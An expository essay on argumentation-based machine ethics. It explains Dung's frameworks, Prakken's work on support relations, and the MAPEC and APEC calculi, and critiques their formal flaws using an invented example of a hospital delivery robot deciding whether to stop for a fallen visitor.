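# Ethical Reasoning for Artificial Agents Modelled as Argumentation

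## Arguments, attacks and supports: the basic ideas

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasoning as a set of arguments for and against a claim, and a procedure for deciding which of them to accept. Researchers have used it to model legal disputes, medical decisions and negotiations between software agents. Some also use it in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into how artificial agents make decisions. In these models, a moral judgement is a claim that rests on reasons, and other reasons can overturn it. The Moral Argumentative Proof-Events Calculus, for example, treats the violation of an ethical principle as a counterargument, which is an argument against another argument.

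The groundwork predates research on ethical artificial agents and is not specific to ethics. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument. The philosopher John Pollock formalised fallible reasoning in the 1980s. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to compute the outcome of a dispute from only a record of which arguments attack which.

### Why an agent might need reasons

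Designers can sensibly give an agent flat prohibitions for some acts, since these are easy to check and hard to talk the agent out of, but a list of prohibitions runs into difficulty when two sound rules conflict over the same act. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, gives an example in which two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. One argues that it may not, because health is a private matter and the politician has refused consent. The other accepts the principle and all the facts but resists the conclusion, because the politician is a cabinet minister, the disease might affect her work, and newspapers may publish whatever has public significance. So far there is no ground for preferring either argument. The first speaker then adds that the disease will probably not affect the minister's work,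 and that when this is so, privacy outranks public significance. This favours the first argument, though someone could still reply that with important officials even a small likelihood of an effect is enough to justify publication.

A machine whose only rule was "never publish private health information" would have reached the same answer on these facts, and also if the disease were certain to impair the minister's judgement. The designer could add an exception for that case, and then another, but as Prakken observes, the rules people reason with rarely come with a complete list of exceptions. An agent that holds its reasons explicitly can take account of a new fact without needing a new set of rules, and a person who disagrees with it can point to the fact or ranking they dispute.

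A rule that is open to good arguments is also open to bad ones, but a designer can limit this risk. Many argumentation systems contain both strict rules, whose conclusions follow with certainty, and rules that create only a presumption. An opponent can attack the use of a strict rule only by denying the facts it starts from, so a designer can make a few prohibitions strict and leave the rest open to argument.

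### The parts of an argument

In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot has promised to bring routine supplies to a ward by a deadline and is on its way. Argument A is its argument for carrying on. The table shows A alongside Toulmin's standard example, which is about the nationality of a man named Harry. The table's definitions are adapted from *The Toulmin pattern*, a short guide by Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory.

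| Part | What it contributes | Harry | The robot's argument A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion to establish | Harry is a British subject | The robot should keep going |
| Data | The facts the argument starts from | Harry was born in Bermuda | The robot promised the ward supplies by a deadline |
| Warrant | The rule that licenses the step from data to claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Whoever promises a delivery should generally make it on time |
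| Backing | What gives the warrant its authority | British nationality law | Wards plan their work around deliveries |
| Qualifier | How much force the data lend the claim | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances that set the warrant aside | Both his parents were foreigners | The ward has cancelled the order |

The scheme can be read as a conversation between an arguer and a persistent challenger. In ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a dictionary entry from a French research laboratory, the arguer makes a claim, the challenger asks what it is based on, and the arguer produces data. The challenger then asks how the data bear on the claim, and the arguer supplies the warrant. People usually leave the warrant unsaid, but a programmer has to state it because a machine has no other way to get from "I promised" to "I should keep going".

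The word "presumably" marks argument A as defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept now but may be withdrawn when new information arrives. Standard deductive logic does not allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after more premises are added. By that standard, anyone who accepts the premises but argues against the conclusion is confused, yet the second speaker in the newspaper dispute did this without being confused. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* traces the idea of defeasibility partly to moral philosophy, where W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 of prima facie moral rules, which hold unless something weightier intervenes. The idea also has roots in law. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that an offer and an acceptance ordinarily make a contract, but that proof that one party was insane can still defeat it. Pollock built defeasible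 reasons into a formal system. In systems of this type, new information leaves existing arguments in place but produces counterarguments that change their standing.

### Three ways to attack

At 10:02 the robot finds a visitor who has fallen in the corridor, which gives it argument B. The data are that a person is lying on the floor, the warrant is that anyone who finds someone in need should stop and help, and the claim is that the robot should stop and help.

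An opponent can undermine B by attacking its data, for instance by showing that the shape on the floor is a dropped coat. An opponent can also rebut B by arguing for an incompatible claim. Arguments A and B rebut each other, since the robot cannot both keep going and stop.

The remaining kind of attack, undercutting, is less familiar but important in ethics. At 10:03 a nurse reaches the visitor, which yields argument C, that stopping is no longer needed. C breaks the link between the fall and the duty to stop, because the warrant was about people who need help from whoever comes along, and this person now has better help. It leaves the premise that the visitor fell intact and gives no reason to deliver supplies. Pollock's example was an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp is no evidence that the object has some other colour, but it undermines the inference from looking red to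 being red. An undercut typically runs one way, and here nothing in B counts against C.

Different authors use these terms differently, which can confuse anyone who reads further. Toulmin's "rebuttal" is an exception to the warrant, so it corresponds to an undercut rather than to what later authors call rebutting. Prakken complains that since 1993 one group of logicians has used "undercut" for an attack on the premises.

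How a designer classifies a conflict can settle it. Suppose the robot's delivery warrant had included the words "unless someone on the route needs help". The fall would then undercut A, and the robot would stop at 10:02 without anyone having to explicitly rank helping above delivering, because the warrant's exception would already imply that ranking.

### Computing what to accept

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set all this inner structure aside. An argumentation framework, in his definition, is a pair AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is a set of ordered pairs. If (X, Y) is in attacks, then X attacks Y. Everything else follows from a few definitions:

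- A set S of arguments is conflict-free when no member of S attacks a member of S: there are no X, Y ∈ S with (X, Y) ∈ attacks.
- S defends an argument X when S attacks everything that attacks X: for every Y with (Y, X) ∈ attacks there is some Z ∈ S with (Z, Y) ∈ attacks. Dung's phrase for this is that X is "acceptable with respect to" S.
- S is admissible when it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
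- Let F(S) = {X ∈ AR : S defends X}. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

To compute the grounded extension of a finite framework, one starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The first round collects the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later round adds any arguments that the current set defends.

At 10:02 the robot has AR = {A, B} and attacks = {(A, B), (B, A)}. Each argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A} and {B}. The set {A, B} is not conflict-free, but {A} is, and it defends its only member because A attacks B in return. The same holds for {B}. This also explains why the grounded extension has to be the smallest solution, since F({A}) = {A} holds as well, but only because A defends itself.

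Neither result helps the robot much, because the grounded rule gives no recommendation and the preferred rule makes leaving the visitor on the floor as defensible as helping. Prakken suggests that the right degree of caution depends on the setting, so a judge deciding on guilt should accept only what holds on every view, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may sensibly pick one and achieve at least that. Picking one suits errands better than duties, since few people would be content with a robot that chose at random between delivering gloves on time and helping an injured person.

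The robot lacks a priority between arguments A and B. In the systems Prakken describes, a rebutting attack succeeds only if its target is not the stronger argument, and he reserves the word "defeat" for attacks that succeed. Dung's "attacks" are already successful in this sense. If B has priority over A, the attack from A on B fails and only (B, A) remains. Then F(∅) = {B} and F({B}) = {B}, so {B} is the grounded extension and the only preferred one, and the robot stops. Dung's definitions do not supply the priority, so somebody has to add it, either as a ranking of rules or, in value-based frameworks, as a ranking of the values that the arguments promote.

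Even without a priority, the preferred extensions can settle side issues that the grounded extension leaves open. Let D be the argument that the robot is free to accept a new errand, and E the argument that it should tell the dispatcher it is busy. A and B both attack D, and D attacks E. The grounded extension is still empty, since every argument has an attacker. The preferred extensions are {A, E} and {B, E}. Both contain E, so the robot should tell the dispatcher it is busy, whatever it does about the visitor. Prakken calls arguments like D and E "floating" and declines to say which way of treating them is correct.

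At 10:03 argument C arrives. Leaving out D and E, attacks = {(A, B), (B, A), (C, B)}. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so F({C}) = {A, C}, and applying F again changes nothing. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, which is also the only preferred extension, and the robot resumes its delivery. It does so even if B has priority over A, because C still attacks B, and in ASPIC+, a widely used framework that Prakken helped to develop, an undercut succeeds regardless of priorities. With that priority, A was defeated outright at 10:02 and is accepted again at 10:03. Reinstatement is the term for accepting a defeated argument again when its attacker is itself defeated.

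Dung opens with the same attack pattern as the one at 10:03. Two people from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government does not recognise his, the second says the same in return, and the first replies that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Dung sums up the outcome with the motto that whoever has the last word laughs best. The motto is also a warning, because the calculation accepts the last argument without testing whether the charge of terrorism is true. If the person in the corridor turned out to be another visitor in a blue tunic, a further argument would undermine C, and argument B, which has priority over A, would be back in force.

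### Why support is different

C helps A only by removing an obstacle, and contains no reason in favour of deliveries. A call from the ward saying it is down to its last box of gloves would support A directly, but Dung's framework cannot represent direct support. One remedy is a bipolar argumentation framework, a triple of arguments, attacks and supports, where the supports are a second set of ordered pairs of arguments. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, who developed the best-known version, had debates in mind. If Mary backs up something John has said, she seems to have made her own argument rather than rewritten his, so the model should show two arguments with a link between them.

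In *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, Prakken objects that a support link between arguments has no clear meaning until someone examines their internal structure. Suppose Mary's argument supports a premise of John's, and her argument fails. If John's argument is unaffected, it is hard to see what her support contributed. If his argument fails too, it does so because of her mistake, even when everyone would have accepted his premise without her support.

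Two cases from Prakken's 2014 conference paper, *On support relations in abstract argumentation as abstractions of inferential relations*, show the difficulty more clearly when adapted to the corridor. In the first, B rests on two facts, that a person is on the floor and that nobody is attending to them. The camera supports the first fact and a motion sensor supports the second. If the sensor proves unreliable, B should be defeated, because it needs both facts. In the second case, B rests only on the fact that a person is on the floor, which both the camera and a passer-by's call support. If the camera proves unreliable, B should still stand, because the call is enough. Both cases produce the same diagram, in which B has two supporters and one of them is defeated. A rule that defeats an argument whenever one of its supporters is defeated therefore gets the first case right and the second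 wrong.

Prakken's remedy is to treat support as part of an argument's structure. The supporting argument replaces the premise it supports, and the two become one longer argument. The second version then has two copies of B, one based on the camera and one based on the call, and the faulty camera defeats only the first. For debates, Prakken also keeps the original, unsupported B and lets whoever evaluates the debate decide whether its premise needs support. This partly answers the point about Mary and John, since John's argument remains in the debate as he made it.

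Some bipolar frameworks contain another rule, under which a supporter inherits the attacks made by the argument it supports. The 2014 paper tests it on Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Under the rule, the statement that Nixon was a Quaker attacks the conclusion that he was not a pacifist, so nobody can accept both, though the two are consistent. The result is worse in the moral case. The robot's promise supports A, and A attacks B, so the promise itself would attack B, and the robot could not accept both that it should stop and that it had made a promise. People who break a promise in order to help a stranger still believe that they made it, and may well owe somebody an apology for breaking it.

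Prakken judges the rival frameworks partly by whether they can reproduce the results of his own framework, ASPIC+. Cohen and colleagues used the same test in 2018 when they compared four kinds of support between structured arguments with three abstract treatments of support. By Prakken's account, they found one full match, between support from a component of an argument and the treatment on which the supported argument cannot stand without its supporter. Even without that test, the examples of the camera and the passer-by show that a diagram of arrows alone omits the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

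Priorities raise the same problem. Suppose the robot is carrying blood for an operation, so that delivering outranks stopping, and suppose that an even stronger rule requires any robot that stops to report a delay. B can then be extended into a longer argument: a person is on the floor, so the robot should stop, so it should report a delay. If the designer compares whole arguments by the last rule each one uses, A defeats B but loses to the longer argument, and the robot reports a delay for a stop it has decided not to make. Prakken gives the abstract form of this example. The solution is to compare A with the step it attacks, the decision to stop. If A defeats that step, it also defeats everything that depends on it.

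## Moral claims as arguments and violations as counterarguments

*Argumentation-Based Logic for Ethical Decision Making* (Almpani, Stefaneas and Frangos, 2022) presents the Moral Argumentative Proof-Events Calculus (MAPEC), a notation for moral reasons and breaches of moral principles. MAPEC takes claim, data and warrant from Toulmin, but it was developed directly from a theory of mathematical proof. This origin explains both the form of the notation and the main difficulty with it.

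### From proofs to moral arguments

The computer scientist Joseph Goguen thought of a proof as something that happens between people at a particular place and time. In his view, words, formulas and diagrams don't amount to a proof until someone interprets them. He called such an occasion a proof-event, and he meant the term to include faulty and unfinished proofs. Almpani's doctoral thesis, *Argumentation and Rule-based Logic in Mathematical Proving and Legal-AI Applications* (2022), follows the idea from Goguen through a first formal calculus to a version that includes arguments. One of her cases is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 357 years to prove. Most of that history consists of failed attempts and objections to them, and a calculus that recorded only the finished proof would omit nearly all of it. In her calculus, a prover puts forward a step, an interpreter checks it, and an objection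 can rebut, undermine or undercut it.

MAPEC applies this arrangement to ethics. A supporter defends an ethical principle as a prover defends a theorem. A violator opposes the supporter by breaking the principle, and the violation counts as the counterargument.

### The parts of an ethical event

Almpani and colleagues call their basic unit an abstract ethical event. Definition 1, in the cleaner notation of the thesis, gives it this form:

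e = ⟨communicate⟨Φ, c⟩, w⟩

- Φ, the Greek capital phi, is the data.
- c is the claim, which they describe as an ethical principle.
- w is the warrant, the inference rules that lead from Φ to c.
- "communicate" marks the data and claim as something an agent puts to others. This is what remains of Goguen's idea that a proof needs an audience.
- e is the whole argument. It belongs to E, the set of ethical events for c. With a star, e* stands for a violation.

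In the delivery robot's argument B, Φ is the visitor's fall, w is the rule about helping people in need, and c is that the robot should stop and help. The violation e* is to drive past the visitor.

Almpani adds three conditions for the mathematical calculus, whose event structure MAPEC reuses. The data must be consistent (Φ ⊬ ⊥), they must yield the claim (Φ ⊢ c), and no smaller part of them may yield it. The last condition excludes unnecessary data, such as the robot's battery level in an argument about the fallen visitor.

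In ethics, the second condition, "Φ ⊢ c", has to mean that c follows from Φ by the rules in w, because no duty follows by ordinary logic from the fact that a person is on the floor. In mathematics, the choice of rules rarely matters much. Almpani refers to a collection of 370 proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, and someone who dislikes Euclid's proof can reach the same theorem with an algebraic one. In the corridor example, w is the only moral part of the argument, so a person who rejects it cannot derive the duty from the fall without a different norm.

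Almpani's thesis swaps the formal conditions for undermining and undercutting, which matters to anyone implementing the calculus. Her explanations of the two terms are standard, but in the formulas undermining negates inference rules and undercutting negates premises.

### Norms as warrants

The warrants come from a system of norms, which Almpani and colleagues describe as a society's principles for ethical behaviour. These norms guide what the supporter argues and does, and shape how others judge it. This identifies the source of the rules but doesn't establish that they are good. MAPEC's intended guarantee also depends on the code it uses, because an agent should carry out only acts it can prove acceptable under a code its human supervisors have laid down. If a hospital's code put every delivery ahead of every visitor, a robot could satisfy the guarantee while leaving people lying on the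 floor.

Almpani and colleagues draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz for the concepts that go with norms. Malle and Scheutz argued in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) that any robot that works with, looks after or helps people needs moral competence, and they used human moral competence as their guide to what that involves. In *Learning How to Behave*, they divide it into five elements. Norms and a moral vocabulary are the constituents, and moral judgement, action and communication are the activities that draw on them.

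The vocabulary in MAPEC has one part for norms and the qualities they favour in agents, one for violations and violators, and one for responses to violations. Norms are represented as ethical events, violations as starred events, and responses as arguments or counterarguments. Responses fit this scheme least well. Malle and Scheutz want a robot to be able to justify its own violations, apologise for them, or say it intends to do better. A justification is an argument, but an apology accepts the norm and admits the violation, so it argues against neither. Almpani and colleagues mention putting things right after a violation as one purpose of moral communication, but MAPEC has no formula for it.

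Malle and Scheutz also hold that nobody can program the whole network of human norms in advance, and that robots will need learning algorithms to acquire and update them. MAPEC starts from norms already written down. Almpani and colleagues allow for gaps by giving the system two modes. In situations its designers anticipated, it uses its existing stock of arguments and actions. In other situations, it falls back on ethical reasoning with whatever resources it has. They do not describe how the second mode would find a warrant missing from the stock, which is the problem the learning algorithms are meant to solve.

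### Dated acts in a context

An abstract ethical event has no date. The earlier calculus of proof-events put a time inside every event, but in Definition 1 the warrant occupies that place, and time returns only when somebody acts. Definition 3 has one formula for each role:

support(e, t) ⇒ᵃ c

attack(e*, t) ⇒ᵃ ¬c

In the first, a supporter defends the principle c with the event e. In the second, a violator contravenes c with the violation e*. The time t is in the brackets next to the event, so it dates the act and lets the temporal predicates of the calculus put acts in order. Almpani and colleagues print the context a above the arrow, so it qualifies the step from the act to the principle by giving the circumstances in which the act counts for or against c.

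Let a be the context in which nobody else is attending to the visitor. If the robot stops, the record is support(e, 10:02) ⇒ᵃ c, and if it drives past, the record is attack(e*, 10:02) ⇒ᵃ ¬c. The context changes when the nurse arrives at 10:03. The robot can then drive past in the same way without attacking anything, because the second formula held only in context a.

A designer could get the same result by leaving the context alone and adding argument C, that the visitor now has better help. Someone can undermine argument C by disputing its datum that the person in the blue tunic is a nurse. A change of context, however, happens outside the arguments, and Definition 3 contains no rule for deciding which context the agent is in. This makes the version with argument C easier to dispute, and so easier to correct, when a robot has to justify itself afterwards.

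In the thesis, the first formula has support(e′, t) in place of support(e, t). In Almpani's mathematical calculus, e′ is a second argument that backs up e. It may be equivalent to e, with the same data and claim but perhaps a different warrant, or it may elaborate on e by adding inference rules. Suppose the hospital has a written policy on falls. The policy leads from the same fact to the same duty without appealing to a general obligation to help, so it gives an equivalent argument. A person who doubts the general obligation may still accept the policy.

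Neither kind of support covers a passer-by's testimony confirming that someone is on the floor, because that testimony supports the data. In the thesis, however, the claim of one argument can serve as a premise of the next, so the testimony can become the first step of a longer argument. Prakken also proposes treating support in general this way.

### Breaking a norm and refuting it

When the robot drives past the visitor, MAPEC concludes "not c", which can mean either that the robot does not help or that it does not owe help. Driving past establishes only that the robot does not help. If the hospital reviews the incident, the camera footage will show that the robot failed to stop, but nobody will take that as a reason to think that robots need not stop for people who have fallen.

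Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, distinguishes these meanings. Let p be the statement that the robot helps the visitor. Then Op means that it ought to be the case that the robot helps, and P¬p means that it is permissible for the robot not to help.

| Formula | Meaning in the corridor | Consistent with Op? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | The robot does not help | Yes |
| ¬Op, equivalent to P¬p | The robot has no duty to help | No |
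| O¬p | The robot has a duty not to help | No, in the standard system |

The standard interpretation of O compares the actual situation with ideal ones, in which everyone does what they ought to do. Op is true when p holds in every ideal situation, and the actual situation need not be one of them. At 10:02 the robot drives past, so ¬p is true. It stops in every ideal situation, so Op is also true. If ¬p and Op could not both be true, nobody could break a rule, because a rule would no longer hold once someone acted against it.

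Zafeirakopoulos, Almpani and Stefaneas (2022), in *Supporting Ethical Decisions in Wearable Technology with Deontic Logic*, recommend deontic logic for stating ethical requirements on wearable devices. Two of them also worked on MAPEC, but its definitions contain no operator for "ought", so the letter c has to stand for both a state of affairs (p) and the norm that it ought to hold (Op). Almpani and colleagues explain c by writing that the supporter considers it immoral "to permit or cause ¬c (to happen)". A thing that can happen is a state of affairs, so c here is p, and the attack formula only records that driving past left the visitor without help, which is true and harmless to the norm. In the thesis, however, Almpani describes moral judgement as a process that ends with the ethical principle being valid or terminated. A visitor's rescue cannot be valid, so on this reading c has to be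 the norm, and an unanswered violation would terminate it.

Suppose e and e* are the only arguments, and e* attacks e. Nothing attacks e*, so Dung's method for computing which arguments to accept gives the grounded extension {e*}. This wrongly implies that the robot cancels its duty to stop by not stopping. Having e and e* rebut each other, as A and B do, would not clearly help. A ranking would then have to decide between them, but e is a piece of reasoning and e* is, so far, a movement along a corridor, and it is unclear what it would mean for a reason to be stronger than a movement.

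The support formula has the same weakness in reverse. If the robot stops, p is true, but this does not establish that it ought to have stopped, since it might have stopped for someone who was tying a shoelace.

The analogy causes no such trouble in mathematics, where a theorem about all right-angled triangles describes them and a single triangle that did not fit would refute it. A norm about people in need does not describe how anyone behaves, so someone ignoring it is not a counterexample. The roles also differ. An interpreter who finds a gap in a proof helps the prover, whereas MAPEC defines anyone who attacks a principle as a violator. The nurse who tells the robot to carry on because she is taking care of the visitor gives a good counterargument to B without violating anything, but MAPEC has no separate role for her.

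### Reading an act as a claim

The best reply on behalf of MAPEC is that a violation usually reflects a view about what is permissible. Someone who deliberately drives past an injured person behaves as though doing so were permissible, and other people can read the act that way. The counterargument is then the implicit claim P¬p. Since P¬p is equivalent to ¬Op, it contradicts the norm Op, so the violator has rebutted the norm.

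Goguen's account of proof gives the reply some support. He held that physical signs become a proof only through interpretation, and bystanders may interpret a passing robot much as they would a spoken refusal. The reply is stronger for the machines that MAPEC is meant for, which take only actions they can prove acceptable. If such a machine is working as designed and drives past the visitor, it has derived that driving past is acceptable, so attributing that claim to it reports its reasoning.

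Written out, the violation now has the same parts as any other argument:

e* = ⟨communicate⟨Ψ, P¬p⟩, w*⟩

The data Ψ might be that the robot promised supplies by a deadline, and the warrant w* might be that such a promise permits it to pass people by. This argument resembles argument A and is open to the same attacks. If helping takes priority over delivering, e prevails and the duty to stop still holds despite the breach. Even a robot with a blocked camera fits the pattern, because it implicitly claims that it may drive on since the corridor is clear. The supporter can answer that the corridor is not clear.

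The reply fails where the violator makes no such claim. Suppose the robot's reasoning software concludes that it ought to stop, but a faulty motor controller drives it past the visitor anyway. The visitor gets no help, even though the only reasoning in the machine supports the norm. A human porter may likewise hurry past the visitor knowing that he ought to stop, and say so afterwards. Treating him as having argued that stopping was optional would attribute to him a claim he did not make.

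This reading also adds a good deal to what Almpani and colleagues wrote. They state that violations are analogous to counterarguments and that e* denotes a violation, but they give the violator in Definition 3 no data or warrant. Counterarguments in the mathematical calculus do have data and a claim, which are easy to borrow. The definitions would also need an operator that separates p from Op, and a rule for inferring a claim from an act, such as "whoever deliberately does something presumably holds that it is permissible". That rule is defeasible. The porter's apology undercuts it by removing the reason to infer from his hurrying past that he thought it permissible. This gives the apology the place in the notation that it lacked before. His failure to help remains a fact, along with any duties that arise from it.

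### What the paper delivers

MAPEC appeared in a special issue of the journal *Studia Humana* that grew out of a 2022 workshop on argumentation logic in Crete. In their introduction to the issue, *Trends in Argumentation Logic*, the editors Almpani, Lisanyuk and Schumann (2022) report that at least two independent reviewers read each submission. They describe the MAPEC paper as creating a tool for verifying whether an agent's decisions are ethically justified. The paper, seven pages long including references, is more preliminary than that description suggests and contains four definitions and a procedure for people who are planning an AI system.

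The procedure has three stages. The planners first identify the normative frame and the agents. In the corridor case, these are the hospital's norms and the robot, visitor, nurse and ward. They then write down the ethical events and rules for each scenario, here stopping and driving on. Finally, they put the rules in order of priority. This order determines which scenario is more ethical, and Definitions 2 and 4 govern the ranking. Almpani and colleagues intend the procedure as a roadmap for early in a project, and contrast it with tools for auditing a finished system.

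Almpani and colleagues leave the construction of algorithms to future research and report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet about how an agent built this way would behave, or whether two teams given the same norms would write the same arguments. The thesis does include a case study, WeaRED, an ethical decision-making system for data privacy in wearable robots. For MAPEC itself, people still have to choose the underlying logic, L, which must be able to express such things as time, events, actions and agents. A deontic logic could supply the missing "ought", but the rule for reading acts as claims would still have to come from elsewhere.

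## When supporting and attacking actions happen

MAPEC records when each supporting and attacking action happens, but these dates don't show whether the duty in question is still in force. Almpani and colleagues refer readers for that to the calculus they extended, the Argumentation-based Proof-Event Calculus (APEC), which has predicates for when an argument enters a dispute, survives an attack or fails. APEC's designers made it for mathematicians, who can wait centuries for a reply to an argument, whereas a robot in a corridor has to move before it knows whether a reply will come.

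### From the event calculus to APEC

APEC takes its treatment of time from the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed in 1986. A fluent, in the event calculus, is a condition that starts, lasts and ends, such as the visitor in the corridor being unattended. Events initiate and terminate fluents, and in between a fluent persists by default. In a common notation:

HoldsAt(f, t₂) if Happens(e, t₁), Initiates(e, f, t₁), t₁ < t₂ and not Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

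Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) holds if an event that terminates the fluent f happens between t₁ and t₂. Suppose the visitor fell at 10:01 with nobody nearby. If the robot knows of no later event that terminated the fluent, it concludes at 10:02 that the visitor is still unattended. This conclusion is defeasible, since the robot would have to withdraw it if it learned that a porter had already reached the visitor.

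This already resembles argumentation, and Hadjisoteriou and Kakas (2012), in *Argumentation and the event calculus*, make the link explicit by treating persistence as something to argue for. They add arguments for persistence from observations and for backward persistence, and describe the result as close to Kowalski and Sergot's original event calculus. In the corridor, a camera image of the visitor on the floor at 10:02 is a reason to think that the visitor is still there at 10:03, and also that the visitor was already there a moment before the image. A witness who saw the visitor walking at that earlier moment could attack the second argument.

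In 2015 Stefaneas and Vandoulakis combined the event calculus with Goguen's idea of a proof as a public occasion. They wrote a proof-event as e = ⟨communicate(Intention, Problem), t⟩, where the intention is an argument, assumption or idea that someone expresses about a problem at time t. They also redefined a fluent as a sequence of such events about one problem, f = {e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}, in order of time. In the event calculus, the visitor being unattended is a fluent, but in the proof-event calculus the fluent is the discussion of what to do about the visitor.

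APEC keeps the sequences and treats each event as an argument that other events can support or attack. Almpani credits the theories of argument behind APEC to Pollock, Toulmin and Kakas.

### Six predicates

The conditions below follow the explanations that accompany APEC's formulas. As before, a star marks a counterargument.

- Happens(e, t): someone puts forward the argument e at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): e opens the sequence f at t. This requires Happens(e, t), adequate support for the claim, and no attack(e*, t).
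- ActiveAt(e, f, t): e has survived so far. For every earlier attack(e*ₙ, tₙ) there is a reply eₙ₊₁ that happens at a later time tₙ₊₁, no later than t, and defeats the attack.
- Clipped(e, f, t₂): there is an attack(e*, t) with t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, where t₁ is the time at which e happened, and nobody has answered it by t₂.
- Terminates(e, f, t₁): there is an attack(e*, t₁) on the claim, data or warrant of e, and there is no reply e₂ at any time t₂ > t₁ that answers it.
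- Valid(e, t): e is active at t, and no counterargument has terminated it.

The formulas have to be read charitably. The one for Initiates joins its conditions with "or" where the explanation has "and". In Terminates, the second condition is ∄e₂, t₂ (Happens(e₂, t₂) → ¬attack(e*, t₁)). If the arrow were ordinary implication, which is true whenever its first half is false, any event that never happens would satisfy the bracket, and no argument could ever terminate. The arrow has to mean that e₂ happens and thereby answers the attack.

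Almpani illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Fermat's statement of 1637 initiates the sequence, and Euler's proof for n = 3 supports it. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé offered a general proof, and Joseph Liouville immediately pointed out that it relied on a false assumption about factoring complex numbers. Lamé had no answer, so his argument terminates. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993 that also had an error. His argument is clipped until his repair in 1994, which makes it active again and makes Fermat's claim valid.

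Lamé's proof and Wiles's first version each met a good counterargument, and just afterwards nobody had answered either one. Lamé's proof counts as terminated and Wiles's as clipped because of what happened later, and nobody watching in late 1993 could have known which term would fit Wiles's.

### The corridor, minute by minute

Let f be the discussion of whether the delivery robot should stop for the visitor, and let B be, as before, the argument that it should. Helping has priority over delivering, so the promise to the ward does not defeat B. This time the person who arrives at 10:03 is wearing a blue tunic but is not a nurse.

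| Time | What happens | What the robot can establish at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The camera shows a visitor on the floor, and the robot forms B | Happens(B, 10:02), Initiates(B, f, 10:02) |
| 10:03 | A woman in a blue tunic kneels beside the visitor, which yields C, that stopping is no longer needed | attack(C, 10:03), Clipped(B, f, 10:03) |
| 10:04 | Nothing new | Clipped(B, f, 10:04) |
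| 10:05 | The woman says that she is a visitor too, which yields G, that nobody qualified is helping | Happens(G, 10:05), ActiveAt(B, f, 10:05), Valid(B, 10:05) |
| 10:06 | A nurse with a hospital badge arrives and takes over | A new attack on B, Clipped(B, f, 10:06) |

"Terminates" does not appear in the table because the robot can never establish it. A single reply is enough to show that an argument has not terminated, and one could always come later. Whether C terminated B at 10:03 therefore depends on what happens in every later minute. At 10:04 the robot cannot tell. At 10:05 it turns out that C had not terminated B, though the robot could not have known this earlier. The nurse's arrival at 10:06 raises the same question again.

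The event calculus avoids this difficulty. A nurse's arrival terminates the state of the visitor being unattended, and this depends only on what happens at that moment. The robot can still be wrong about whether the person is a nurse, but it does not need to know the future to apply the rule.

The entry for 10:05 also shows why Valid must be read loosely. Its formula requires an argument to have been active at every earlier time, and B was not active at 10:03 or 10:04, so on a strict reading B would not be valid at 10:05 either. But Wiles's argument was also clipped for a year, and in the Fermat example the fact that it is active in 1994 is enough to make the theorem valid. The intended test must therefore be whether the argument is active now.

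The swapped conditions for undermining and undercutting cause a different problem. Let β be the claim of the counterargument, wᵢ the inference rules of the attacked argument, and φᵢ its premises.

| Attack | Explanation in words | Published condition | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | Attacks a premise | β ↔ ¬(⋂wᵢ) | ¬prem(e): the premises fail |
| Undercutting | Attacks an inference rule | β ↔ ¬(⋂φᵢ) | ¬inferrul(e): the rules fail |

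The explanations and outcomes are right, but the conditions for undercutting and undermining need to be swapped. C is an undercut, yet the published condition classes an attack on a rule as undermining, and the outcome of undermining is that the premises fail. A robot that followed the formulas would therefore log that nobody had fallen. The error does not affect whether an argument is clipped or terminated, because an attack on any part of the argument is enough, but it would mislead anyone who later asked the robot why it had driven on.

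### Acting before the dispute has ended

If a robot resumed its delivery only after establishing that B had terminated, it would wait in the corridor until its battery ran out, even with the nurse working beside it. If it instead resumed as soon as B was clipped, it would leave at 10:03, two minutes before it could learn that it had drawn the wrong conclusion from the tunic.

The obvious repair is to set a deadline d, the latest time at which a reply can count, and to restrict the second condition of Terminates to replies with t₁ < t₂ ≤ d. At d, the robot can then check its record to determine whether the condition holds. APEC nearly has this already, since Clipped covers only attacks and replies up to a stated time. A designer could set that time to d and let the robot act on the result.

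APEC has no way to choose d. In the corridor, the robot leaves too early with a deadline of 10:04 but not with one of 10:05, and nobody could have known this at 10:03. A designer has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of leaving wrongly. A few minutes matter little if the robot is carrying routine supplies, but even one minute may be too long if it is carrying blood for an operation. The robot would then be justified in leaving in one case and staying in the other, even though the woman and her tunic are the same. The deadline therefore belongs among the moral premises, where people can dispute it.

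The deadline should also permit an action without ending the discussion. If G arrives after d, it is still an answer to C, and the robot may still be able to turn back. Similarly, mathematicians would reconsider Lamé's proof if someone repaired it, but they work on other things in the meantime.

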